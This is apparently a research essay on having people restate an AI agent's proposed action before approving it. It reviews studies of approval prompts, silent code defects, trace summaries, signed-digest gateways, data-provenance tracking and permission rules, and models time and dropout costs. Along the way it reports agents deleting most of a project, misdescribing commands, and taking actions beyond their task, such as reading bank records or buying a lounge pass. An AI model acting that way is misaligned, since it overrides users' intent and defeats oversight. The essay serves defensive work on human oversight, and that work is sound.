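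Habits formed elsewhere can make people pay less attention even to a prompt they rarely see. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, had 600 online workers sort pictures of Batman into photographs and drawings. After each picture, a box reported the worker's score, and the worker had to click "continue". Some workers got a security warning after 14 of these boxes, and others got it before they had seen any. Those who had clicked through the boxes paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to heed it, although they were seeing it for the first time. The effect depended on how closely the warning resembled the boxes. To test whether tiredness explained the result, the researchers showed some workers a picture of a duck instead of a warning, and concluded that it didn't.

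Even if an agent asks for a restatement only before deletions, the approver may still respond out of a habit formed on fifty ordinary "allow" prompts. Having to type would stop them from clicking straight through, but they might start copying the name before noticing that the action is a deletion. Giving deletions a window that looks nothing like the everyday prompt should reduce this risk without taking any of the approver's time.

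## Errors that an accurate restatement lets through

A programmer who reads a prompt carefully and types the right name can still approve something harmful. They may not know enough to judge the action, or the harm may come from a detail they didn't have to restate. The command may do something other than what the prompt describes. Or the action may be harmless by itself but complete a harmful sequence. Each of these cases needs its own remedy.

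### Approvers who can't judge the action

Suppose the online shop's owner, who isn't a programmer, asks an agent to fix a failing connection to the company that processes card payments. The agent proposes to turn off certificate checking for payments-api, the program that makes the connection. The owner correctly types "payments-api". But they don't know that the program uses the certificate to distinguish the payment company from an impostor, so typing the name gives them no reason to refuse, and their approval is a mistake rather than a slip.

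Mitchell and colleagues write that an approver has to assess each decision "as a task expert" while keeping track of the agent's plan and what it has already done. Many approvers will not meet this standard, because people often give agents work they couldn't do themselves.

Even people with relevant knowledge miss many errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming write six small pieces of software with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks and visibly failed the supplied tests in another two. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. In one of these, it failed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

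Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the required tests. But often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work, which wouldn't necessarily expose the defect. In 35 cases they produced evidence that did expose it, such as a wrong total on the screen, but in five of those they didn't realise what they were seeing. Making them copy out the wrong total probably wouldn't have helped, because they also needed to know the correct total.

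Participants who fixed a silent defect spent about 11 minutes on the task, compared with 6 for those who missed it, and they spent a larger share of that time not typing (62% against 43%). They may have been reading and thinking, though finding a defect also creates more work. Either way, keystrokes are a poor measure of how well someone is reviewing an agent's work, which is a problem for restatement because it consists of typing.

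The obvious remedy is to send the request to someone who can judge it. The shop owner's prompt could go to whoever maintains the payment system, or at least include an explanation that the change would let an impostor collect customers' card details. Feedback may also help. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had worked. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They didn't check more often afterward, but their checks were better targeted. Practice could explain some of this improvement.

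Another approach is to involve people while the agent works. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an agent that pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. It shows the formula and the cells involved, and the user can ask questions or correct that step alone. Sixteen people tried both this agent and an equally capable one that didn't pause. The researchers report that users of the pausing agent caught errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. However, pausing doesn't give people the knowledge they need to judge a step. In an earlier trial with eight people, participants often didn't know what to question, and all of them wanted a "second pair of eyes".

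### Harm in a detail that nobody restated

An office worker asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for 400 dollars, and the agent sets the payment to repeat every month. The approval prompt makes the worker type only the supplier's name and the amount. Both are right, so the restatement doesn't catch the error.

Restating two fields might even make the worker less likely to notice the third. The experiments with computer dialogs didn't test this, because the suspicious text was always in the line that people had to retype. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) offers only indirect evidence. Participants supervised agents that used websites containing dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a box already ticked for a paid extra. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the trick when supervising an agent than when using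 the website themselves, often because they stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But they were less aware of the dark patterns, which the researchers attribute to attentional tunnelling, where concentrating on one thing makes people miss others. The screen split their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, so a short approval prompt may not have the same effect.

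Designers can reduce the risk by choosing which detail the worker must restate for each request. If the worker has paid a supplier 20 times but never by standing order, the software could ask how often the payment should be made. Fixed limits are more dependable for details that rarely need to vary. For example, the payment system could block agents from setting up repeating payments, so workers wouldn't need to spot them.

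Some harmful details are assumptions the agent made, so they don't appear in any field. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's trace, the record of its reasoning and actions. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for children and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. Restating the final figure would not have revealed that it was based partly on a guess.

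The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements followed by the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each format came with different questions, so the format may not account for all of the difference. The checklist took longest, at nearly nine minutes per answer versus about six and a half for the others. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. An approver who restates a sensible-looking step could easily be persuaded in the same way.

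For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant screenshots. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with this design and 35 of 48 without it, which is nearly the same. They spotted wrong answers faster with it, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed, since some were wrong. A restatement box that turns green when the name matches might be just as reassuring, even though a matching name doesn't show that the rest of the action is correct.

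Better access to evidence makes checking easier. *HANSEL* (2026) tested an interface that puts the evidence for a web agent's answer next to the answer. Among trials where people reached the right verdict, they never left the interface in 23 of 46 with this design, compared with 2 of 42 with an ordinary one. This shows that they needed to search less, but doesn't measure whether they caught more errors.

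### Commands that don't match their description

Suppose the prompt reads "Clear the test database orders-staging", but the command behind it deletes orders-prod. The agent wrote the sentence and the command separately and got one of them wrong. The programmer correctly types "orders-staging", as the sentence says, and the command deletes the real orders. If the software compares the answer only with the sentence, it won't catch the error, because the two match.

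The remedy is to have trusted software write the text that the approver reads and restates, working from the exact action about to run. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes such a design. The agent sends its proposed action to a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent can't control. The gateway puts the action into a standard form that lists the tool and every detail, such as each recipient of an email. It stores this version and writes the prompt from it. The agent may add an explanation, but the prompt marks it as untrusted and shows it separately.

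The gateway also computes a digest of the stored action, a short code that changes if any detail of the action changes. The approver's phone signs the digest, and the gateway then runs only that action, once. If the agent changes the database name in the action after the programmer has approved it, the approval doesn't cover the changed action.

There is a precedent in European payment rules, which tie the code that authorises a remote payment to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. Kodathala and colleagues extend this from two fields to the whole action, so an approver who has restated only the amount has still not authorised a change to the delivery date.

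For a restatement requirement, this means taking the key field from the stored action, both when writing the prompt and when checking the answer. The programmer in the example would then see "Delete database orders-prod" and could object.

Kodathala and colleagues tested their design with simulated approvers and AI models, so their results don't measure how often people would catch such errors. The case for the principle is mostly logical. If the agent writes the text, an approver can read every word, restate it correctly and still not know what will run. The researchers also acknowledge that a person can approve a harmful action even when the prompt shows it accurately.

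An exact description of a command may still conceal its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports from users of AI agents and found that 31 involved prompts that showed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files. One example was "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs a script that can contain anything, including an instruction to delete a folder. Even if a gateway reproduced the command perfectly and the approver typed "setup.py" correctly, neither would reveal the deletion.

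In such cases the software has to determine the effect before it prompts the approver. It could run the script on a copy of the files, report that 212 of them would be deleted, and make the approver restate that number. This won't always work, because a script may behave differently on the real system or send a message that nobody can retract. If the software can't determine what a command will do, it would be better to state that in the prompt and restrict what the command can access than to have the approver retype the command's name.

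### Harmless steps in a harmful sequence

A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the individual invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user correctly types the auditor's name and the file name. The software runs the action that the prompt described, and the auditor receives the data that the user meant to keep private.

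This example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a study in which 80 unpaid volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests were harmful. Some were clearly wrong from the request alone, such as a message to a forbidden recipient, while others were wrong only because of earlier steps. The researchers assigned 20 volunteers to each of four interfaces.

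The simplest interface described the action briefly, like an ordinary approval prompt. Another gave the action's exact details. A third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, which the researchers call a ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the action's consequence. It quoted the instruction at the top and highlighted the earlier steps that mattered. Just above the buttons, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The user still had to decide whether that broke the instruction.

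| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved the fewest harmful requests when they used the ledger, but they took twice as long as with the short description and refused slightly more harmless requests. The ledger's advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, harmful approvals were an estimated 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

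Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The two simpler interfaces didn't show the user's instruction, so some of the improvement may have come from reminding people of the rule. Real users wrote the instruction themselves, although they may have forgotten its wording by the time the prompt appears. Far fewer than half of the requests they see are harmful, so they also have less reason to stay alert.

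The ledger seemed to help people catch requests that were wrong on their face (they approved 7 of 40, against 10 of 40 with the log) and requests that were wrong because of earlier steps (22 of 80, against 29 of 80). When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either interface. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three files, and the researchers suggest a diagram or a step-by-step account instead.

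This works only if software tracks where data came from. In the researchers' system, a new file inherits the origins of every file the agent used to make it, so report.csv counts as containing raw invoices despite its name. Before the agent sends a file, the software compares the file's origins with the user's instruction and classifies the action as allowed, forbidden or unknown.

The same software can also block actions without asking anyone. In simulated office tasks with two small AI models, blocking everything forbidden or unknown cut the number of harmful runs from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. When the software's records were incomplete, far fewer harmless tasks were completed, only 76.7%. The researchers propose sending unknown cases to a person and saying what evidence is missing, which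 seems a better use of an approver's attention than having them retype the name of an approved auditor.

Designers could also have the approver restate the limit instead of the action. Before displaying the file, the software could show the question "What may the auditor receive?" An approver who answers "totals only" and then reads that the file contains raw invoices would have both facts in mind. This would be a form of blind entry, but it would work only if the approver remembers setting a limit, and nobody seems to have tested it.

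### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have made people restate an AI agent's proposed action before approving it. The studies of agents described above changed what approvers saw or when they saw it, but none required them to reproduce any part of the action.

The closest study is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think about something before they can continue. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, an AI system supplied a plan and a draft based on it, and three of the five plans contained a deliberate error. One group clicked "Proceed" after reading the plan and draft. Another had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and a third had to pick the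 most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A fourth group answered both kinds of question. Everyone then gave written feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the error.

None of the groups that answered questions differed significantly from the group that only clicked, in accuracy or in how often they accepted a faulty plan. People who answered the assumption questions did significantly better on both measures than people who answered the what-if questions. But when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumption group had lower odds of accurate feedback than the group that only clicked (odds ratio 0.45). The abstract's conclusion that the assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than the results support. Ghosh and colleagues do cite earlier work in which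 forcing people to think reduced their reliance on wrong AI suggestions.

This result suggests that extra effort before approval doesn't always improve people's judgement, but the study didn't test restatement. The questions had no right or wrong answers, so the software could never find a mismatch. Participants had already rated the plan and draft before the questions appeared, and may have been reluctant to change their minds. Judging whether an essay plan is flawed is also different from noticing a wrong database name, which mainly takes attention.

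A direct test would randomly assign people to click, wait as long as typing would take, copy a visible name, or type the name without seeing it. The agent would occasionally propose the wrong target, and at other times an action with a harmful detail elsewhere, a misleading description or a harmful history. Measuring how often people catch each type of error would show whether restating helps only with wrong targets, as the hospital evidence suggests, and whether it makes people worse at noticing other errors.

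The researchers would also have to count how many harmless actions people refuse. In the browser game that Wauters analysed, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Some of the other players who caught every threat had blocked everything. A tedious typing requirement could similarly raise the catch rate by leading people to refuse more actions, whether harmful or not.

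### The case for catching only slips

A defender of restatement can accept all of these failures and reply that the requirement was never meant to catch them. Re-entering a patient's initials apparently prevented many orders for the wrong patient, even though it doesn't show whether a drug is the right treatment.

Requiring a restatement is still worthwhile if two conditions hold. Slips must be able to do serious harm, as when a programmer who wanted an empty test database approves the deletion of every real order. Something else must also guard against errors of judgement, such as a colleague's review, a limit on payments or an automated check. According to Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, Anthropic's automated check caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the study where human approvers caught 13.6%.

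Restatement can also draw on the approver's independent expectation of what the agent should do, which an automated check lacks. A program can trace where a file came from or recognise a script that deletes folders, and it can do so as well for the thousandth command as for the first. But if the agent has permission to delete either of two databases and the programmer said only "clear the database", the programmer may be the only one who knows which they meant.

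The reply is weaker when the approver is the only safeguard. The shop owner who typed "payments-api" needed advice about certificates, and typing the name correctly may have made them more confident that they had checked the change properly. The people in the dialog experiments who recognised the false publisher's name and installed the software anyway needed an explanation of what the odd spelling meant.

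A manager can make a similar error when reading the organisation's records, by taking the log entry "approved by the owner" to mean that somebody judged the change to be safe. An entry such as "owner confirmed the program's name; nobody reviewed the security setting" would be more accurate and would show which check is still missing.

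## Time costs, workarounds and when the requirement pays

Many agent products let approvers turn off approval prompts, and a restatement requirement can't catch slips once the prompts are off. The people who get the most prompts have the most reason to turn them off. Whether the requirement is worthwhile therefore depends on how many approvers do this, how long the typing takes, how much damage the slips would have done, and how many harmless actions people give up because of the extra work.

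### How approvers get out

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts automatic approval as a cause in 80 (28%) of its 290 reports of agents misusing files. It says users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. One Cursor user turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

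The 28% doesn't measure how dangerous automatic approval is, because people rarely report the many sessions in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier Anthropic data showing that new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give the agent more freedom.

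Many other users skip only some of the approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule to allow some of these commands in advance. Many of the rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything, since a Python program can also delete files.

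An annoyed approver can also switch to another product, or sometimes to another mode of the same product. Yao and colleagues found that 16 of 25 open-source applications for running agents have no approval step for destructive tools by default. *How Agents Ask for Permission* reports that ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action its permission settings covered, and users could not turn this off. But ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking, so someone tired of the chat's prompts could do the same job there.

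People differ in how much they want to supervise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. Approvers would probably also differ in how long they put up with a restatement requirement, with some giving up on the first day and others never.

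Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64% of the developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

Nobody appears to have measured how many approvers would switch off a requirement to restate an agent's proposed actions. The hospital trial doesn't show this, because its providers couldn't switch re-entry off. An employer could create similar conditions for agents, since Anthropic lets administrators set the permission mode for a whole organisation. But approvers who can't switch the requirement off may abandon the action instead.

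### A drug alert that stopped too much

A trial published in 2010 shows how that can do harm. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can cause bleeding when a patient takes both. Brian Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals in Philadelphia to one of two safeguards. In one group, a pharmacist intervened when a clinician ordered the combination, which was already the usual practice. The other group got what the researchers called a "nearly hard stop", in which the ordering software blocked the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine calls the way clinicians had to certify this a "deliberately inconvenient method".

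Clinicians went ten minutes without reordering the drug after 57.2% of the 194 nearly hard stops, compared with 13.5% of the 148 alerts in the pharmacist group. But the university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had waited for a drug they needed immediately. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

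Penn Medicine's press release says the delays injured nobody, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the system "actually hurt people". He may have been counting the delays themselves as harm.

If the hard-stop group had responded like the pharmacist group, about 85 more of its alerts would have ended with a reorder, so there was roughly one delayed treatment for every 21 orders prevented. Whether preventing those orders justified the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, but the trial counted orders, not bleeds. It also counted an order that the clinician didn't repeat as a "desired response" even if the patient needed the drug, so software that blocked every order would have scored 100%. Any test of restatement should avoid this flaw.

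The review board had at first rejected the study because it thought the hard stop would so obviously work that it would be unethical to leave half the clinicians with the pharmacist.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and almost all found that alerts improved prescribing. The Philadelphia trial was one of two that the reviewers singled out for harm. A restatement requirement should also put people off less than the hard stop did, since being asked to type a name doesn't imply that the action is wrong. Still, an approver who gives up on a harmless action may leave a supplier unpaid or a security update uninstalled, and nobody is likely to trace the consequences back to the prompt.

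### Deciding in advance

Standing rules are meant to reduce the number of prompts while keeping the user in control. For example, a user might decide beforehand that the agent may always send messages, must ask before spending money and must never delete anything. In August 2026, Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested such rules with 113 people who worked outside the software industry.

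All of them supervised the same 18 actions in a simulated day. Eleven were necessary for the agent's assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group answered a prompt for every action. Another answered prompts only for the ten actions that an AI reviewer hadn't cleared. The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

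People who wrote rules, together with those rules, blocked about 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 60% for people who answered every prompt and 54% for those with the AI reviewer. After adjustment, the gap between writing rules and answering every prompt was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan assigned later recruits only to the rules group, which weakens the comparison, but earlier recruits showed the same pattern.

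Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which returned the decision to them as an ordinary prompt. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 by hand. Every action involving private information went beyond the task, yet only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for that category.

It isn't clear why they approved more than the group that saw every action. Perhaps they felt their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases. They reported feeling as much in control as everyone else.

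The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person but saved little time. Including the time spent writing the rules, people averaged 129 seconds with them and 142 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving should grow over weeks of use, since people write the rules only once.

Adding a restatement to the "ask" prompts might not have fixed this, because people agreed to the lounge pass even though it was plain to see. A rule that made the decision for them would have helped more, though "never" blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

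### Seconds per slip caught

If restating adds *t* seconds to each approval, a share *p* of the proposed actions contains a slip, and restating catches a share *d* of those slips, then

seconds spent per slip caught = *t* / (*p* × *d*)

In the hospital trial of re-entry, *t* was 6.6 seconds and *d* was 0.40. At those values, 1,000 approvals take an extra 6,600 seconds. If one action in 1,000 contains a slip, they catch 0.4 slips on average, so each slip caught takes 16,500 seconds, or about 4.6 hours. If one action in 50 contains a slip, each slip caught takes 825 seconds, or about 14 minutes.

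Both values of *p* are invented, and the true value will differ between agents and tasks. As agents improve, *p* falls and approvers spend more time restating actions for each slip they catch. A requirement that is worth the time this year may not be next year, unless the remaining slips are very harmful.

The value of *t* is also uncertain. In the dialog experiments, people who had to retype a line took about 13 seconds per dialog even after practice, which would raise the estimate from 4.6 hours to 9. Yan's participants spent about nine seconds on each "ask" prompt without typing anything, so adding 6.6 seconds would increase that time by nearly three quarters.

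Most agent products already require a click to approve an action. If a click catches 16% of slips, going by the hospital trial, restating catches only 24 more in every hundred. When one action in 1,000 contains a slip, catching each additional slip takes up to 7.6 hours of approvers' time.

The formula doesn't include how often the action comes up. A programmer who deletes ten databases a month spends about a minute a month restating the deletions, while one who restates 200 commands a day spends 22 minutes a day. If their agents make errors at the same rate per action, both programmers spend the same time per error caught, so time alone is no reason to reserve restatement for rare actions. The reason to do so is that many people will disable a prompt to save 22 minutes a day, but few will to save a minute a month.

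### How much dropout cancels the gain

Let *r* be the share of slips that restating catches and *c* the share that clicking catches. If a share *q* of approvals moves to automatic approval with no other check, nobody catches the slips among them. Restating then catches more than clicking only while

(1 − *q*) × *r* > *c*

If *r* is 0.40 and *c* is 0.16, the gain disappears when *q* reaches 60%. Restating then catches 40% of the slips in the remaining 40% of approvals, or 16% of all slips.

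These inputs come from hospital ordering. The catch rates are reductions in the odds of an error, which is a fair approximation when errors are rare. Some of the trial's flagged events were coincidences, and allowing for them raises both catch rates in the same proportion, so the break-even point stays at 60%.

*q* is a share of approvals, and a few people may handle most of them. If a tenth of the approvers receive half of the prompts, and only they switch to automatic approval, *q* is 50% even though nine in ten approvers have not switched. Restating would then catch 20% of all slips, barely more than clicking would.

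People can also give one-click approval without thinking. If a quarter of these approvals are automatic, clicking catches only 12% of all slips, and restating catches more until 70% of restatements are automatic too.

The result changes more if the people who leave still have some protection. Suppose an automated check catches a share *s* of the slips in the approvals they no longer see. Restating then beats clicking as long as (1 − *q*) × *r* + *q* × *s* > *c*. If *s* is at least as large as *c*, no amount of dropout cancels the gain. If *s* is 0.10, the break-even dropout rate rises from 60% to 80%.

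Anthropic's automated check did far better than people at catching dangerous commands, so *s* may be high for commands that look destructive. It is probably much lower when the agent picks the wrong one of two permitted databases and only the programmer knows which was meant. Even so, designers should make sure that turning off restatement always switches to a mode with an automated check.

### What a slip has to cost

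Hours per slip are hard to judge without knowing what the slip would have done. Let *L* be the loss from an uncaught slip and *w* the cost of one second of the approver's time. Let *a* be the share of harmless actions that people abandon because of the requirement, and *V* the value lost each time. Compared with clicking, the average gain per action is

*p* × [(1 − *q*) × *r* − *c*] × *L* − (1 − *q*) × *w* × *t* − (1 − *p*) × *a* × *V*

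The formula subtracts the cost of the approvers' time and the value of the abandoned actions from the losses that restating prevents. Setting it to zero gives the smallest loss at which the requirement pays. The table assumes that an hour of the approver's time costs 60 dollars, so each restatement costs 11 cents, and that an abandoned action was worth 10 dollars. Catch rates and typing time are the hospital values, and the other inputs are illustrative.

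| Actions with a slip | Approvals lost to dropout | Harmless actions abandoned | Restating pays if a slip costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0% | 0% | $23 |
| 1 in 50 | 30% | 5% | $240 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 0% | $460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 0% | $640 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 0% | $1,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 5% | $2,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 5% | $4,800 |

Losing a shop's real orders would easily exceed any of these amounts, while overwriting a draft that the agent can rewrite in a minute would exceed none of them.

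Abandoned actions may be the largest cost of the requirement, and a designer who measures only typing time will miss it. If people abandon 5% of harmless actions worth 10 dollars each, the loss is about 50 cents per action, over four times the cost of the typing. In one of the dialog experiments, having to retype a harmless request lowered consent by 34 percentage points. An effect that large would raise the threshold to more than 14,000 dollars. Approvers of an agent's work should give up far less often, because they want the task done, while those participants had little reason to care about a game's cookie.

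The loss also depends on whether anyone can repair the damage. Among the reports with known outcomes in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31% of the harm was easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% was wholly or partly permanent. The same command can fall into any of these groups. Deleting orders-prod is disastrous if there is no backup but much less serious if there is one from an hour ago, so software could require typing only when it finds no recent backup.

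### Which actions to restate

The requirement is best suited to rare, irreversible actions with a short key field that the approver can judge. Rarity limits dropout and habituation, and a wrong approval causes a larger loss when the action can't be undone. A short field takes little time to type, but typing it helps only if the approver can judge it.

Deleting a production database meets all of these conditions for a programmer who knows the shop's systems. Editing a file doesn't meet them if the software keeps earlier versions, since anyone can restore one. Turning off certificate checking doesn't meet them when the approver is the shop owner, who can't tell whether it is safe. Emails are irreversible but frequent, so an office might require restatement only when the agent writes to someone outside the company for the first time.

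Developers' preferences support this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of respondents wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous (respondents could choose several answers). The approver's knowledge helps most when instructions are ambiguous, but asking the approver a question would often be better than requiring a restatement, because the agent may not have settled on a target yet.

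AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests letting agents read without approval, having one person approve low-risk changes, and applying stricter approval to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It advises developers to sort actions into these groups with fixed rules, since text planted by an attacker could lead an AI model to classify a dangerous request as low-risk. For routine operations, a person can approve a narrow pattern of actions once instead of approving each action. High-risk operations should either be excluded from this standing approval or need fresh confirmation at set intervals.

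A product can also keep its most important prompt when the user turns off the rest. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which agents help scientists run large computations. Submitting a computation still requires confirmation after the user has switched off confirmation for routine shell commands. The agent can edit files in the user's project freely but must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory, where it might change its own permission settings. An "autopilot" setting removes all confirmation, but a user who is only tired of routine prompts doesn't need it. By contrast, Codex's automatic review covers every tool in the session, so users who turn it on can't keep manual approval for deletions alone.

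For the rarest and most dangerous actions, the agent could leave the job to the person. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed asks the agent to justify a deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it personally. This goes further than restating the action, because the person has to find the target without relying on the agent's choice.

Hospital experience also supports keeping such interruptions rare. In one study mentioned in TechTarget's article on a review of hard stops, the researchers thought clinicians had accepted the stops because there were few of them.

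### Delays, displays, undo and fewer prompts

A short delay is the least demanding substitute for typing. In the emergency departments where doctors had to wait 2.5 seconds, wrong-patient orders fell by 30%. If a delay catches 30% of slips and restating catches 40%, restating loses its advantage once an extra 25% of approvals drop out, compared with 60% when the alternative is an ordinary click. The 30% and 40% figures come from different hospitals, so the comparison is rough. A delay also can't supply the independent answer that blind entry provides. Typing did better than waiting when dialogs came in bursts, but bursts are also when people are most likely to turn a requirement off.

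A clearer display should come before either, because retyping part of a prompt does little good if the prompt doesn't explain what will happen. A better prompt can't help people who no longer see it, but it might keep some users from opting out. The researchers who studied the 290 reports think that excessive and uninformative prompts together drive users to allow everything.

Being able to undo an action reduces the loss from a slip even if nobody notices it beforehand. The same researchers built a file system called YoloFS, which holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files have changed and can reverse the changes itself. In 11 tests, a routine-looking command secretly did damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight of them. In the other three, it considered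 the changes normal, but the original files stayed intact until the user decided. A program stood in for the user, so the tests don't show how often a person would notice damage the agent missed.

Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports where researchers could tell when they noticed it. That favours an undo period, although people who never notice any harm don't report it. Undo can't take back an email that the recipient has read or a password that an attacker has seen, which is why YoloFS still prompts the user before an agent reads sensitive files. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo, but didn't test this.

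Fewer prompts take less of the user's time and make leaving less tempting. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and it succeeded about equally often. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested, with 16 participants, a system that reuses narrow permissions, such as sending email only to addresses at one company. The system let 41.9% of the agent's actions through without a new prompt. Participants chose a narrow permission 46.3% of the time, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary design. Narrow permissions avoid some of the trouble in Yan's experiment, where each rule had to cover everything from a requested taxi to an unwanted lounge pass.

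Extra prompts can sometimes save time, though. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of supervising agents that made mistakes in multi-step tasks: checking the work only at the end, or also checking it at points along the way. A mathematical model chose these points by weighing the time for each check against the time for redoing work. Checking along the way shortened the tasks by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it. Without these checks, an early error spoils everything built on it. People could fix the errors in this study by repeating steps, so the model doesn't cover an irreversible deletion.

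Restatement can be combined with these measures. If software holds an agent's file changes until the end of a session, the user could review them all at once and type something only if they include a serious deletion. For example, a programmer whose agent has run 80 commands would see one prompt warning that accepting the changes will permanently delete 212 files from the customer-invoices folder, and would have to type the folder's name to continue.
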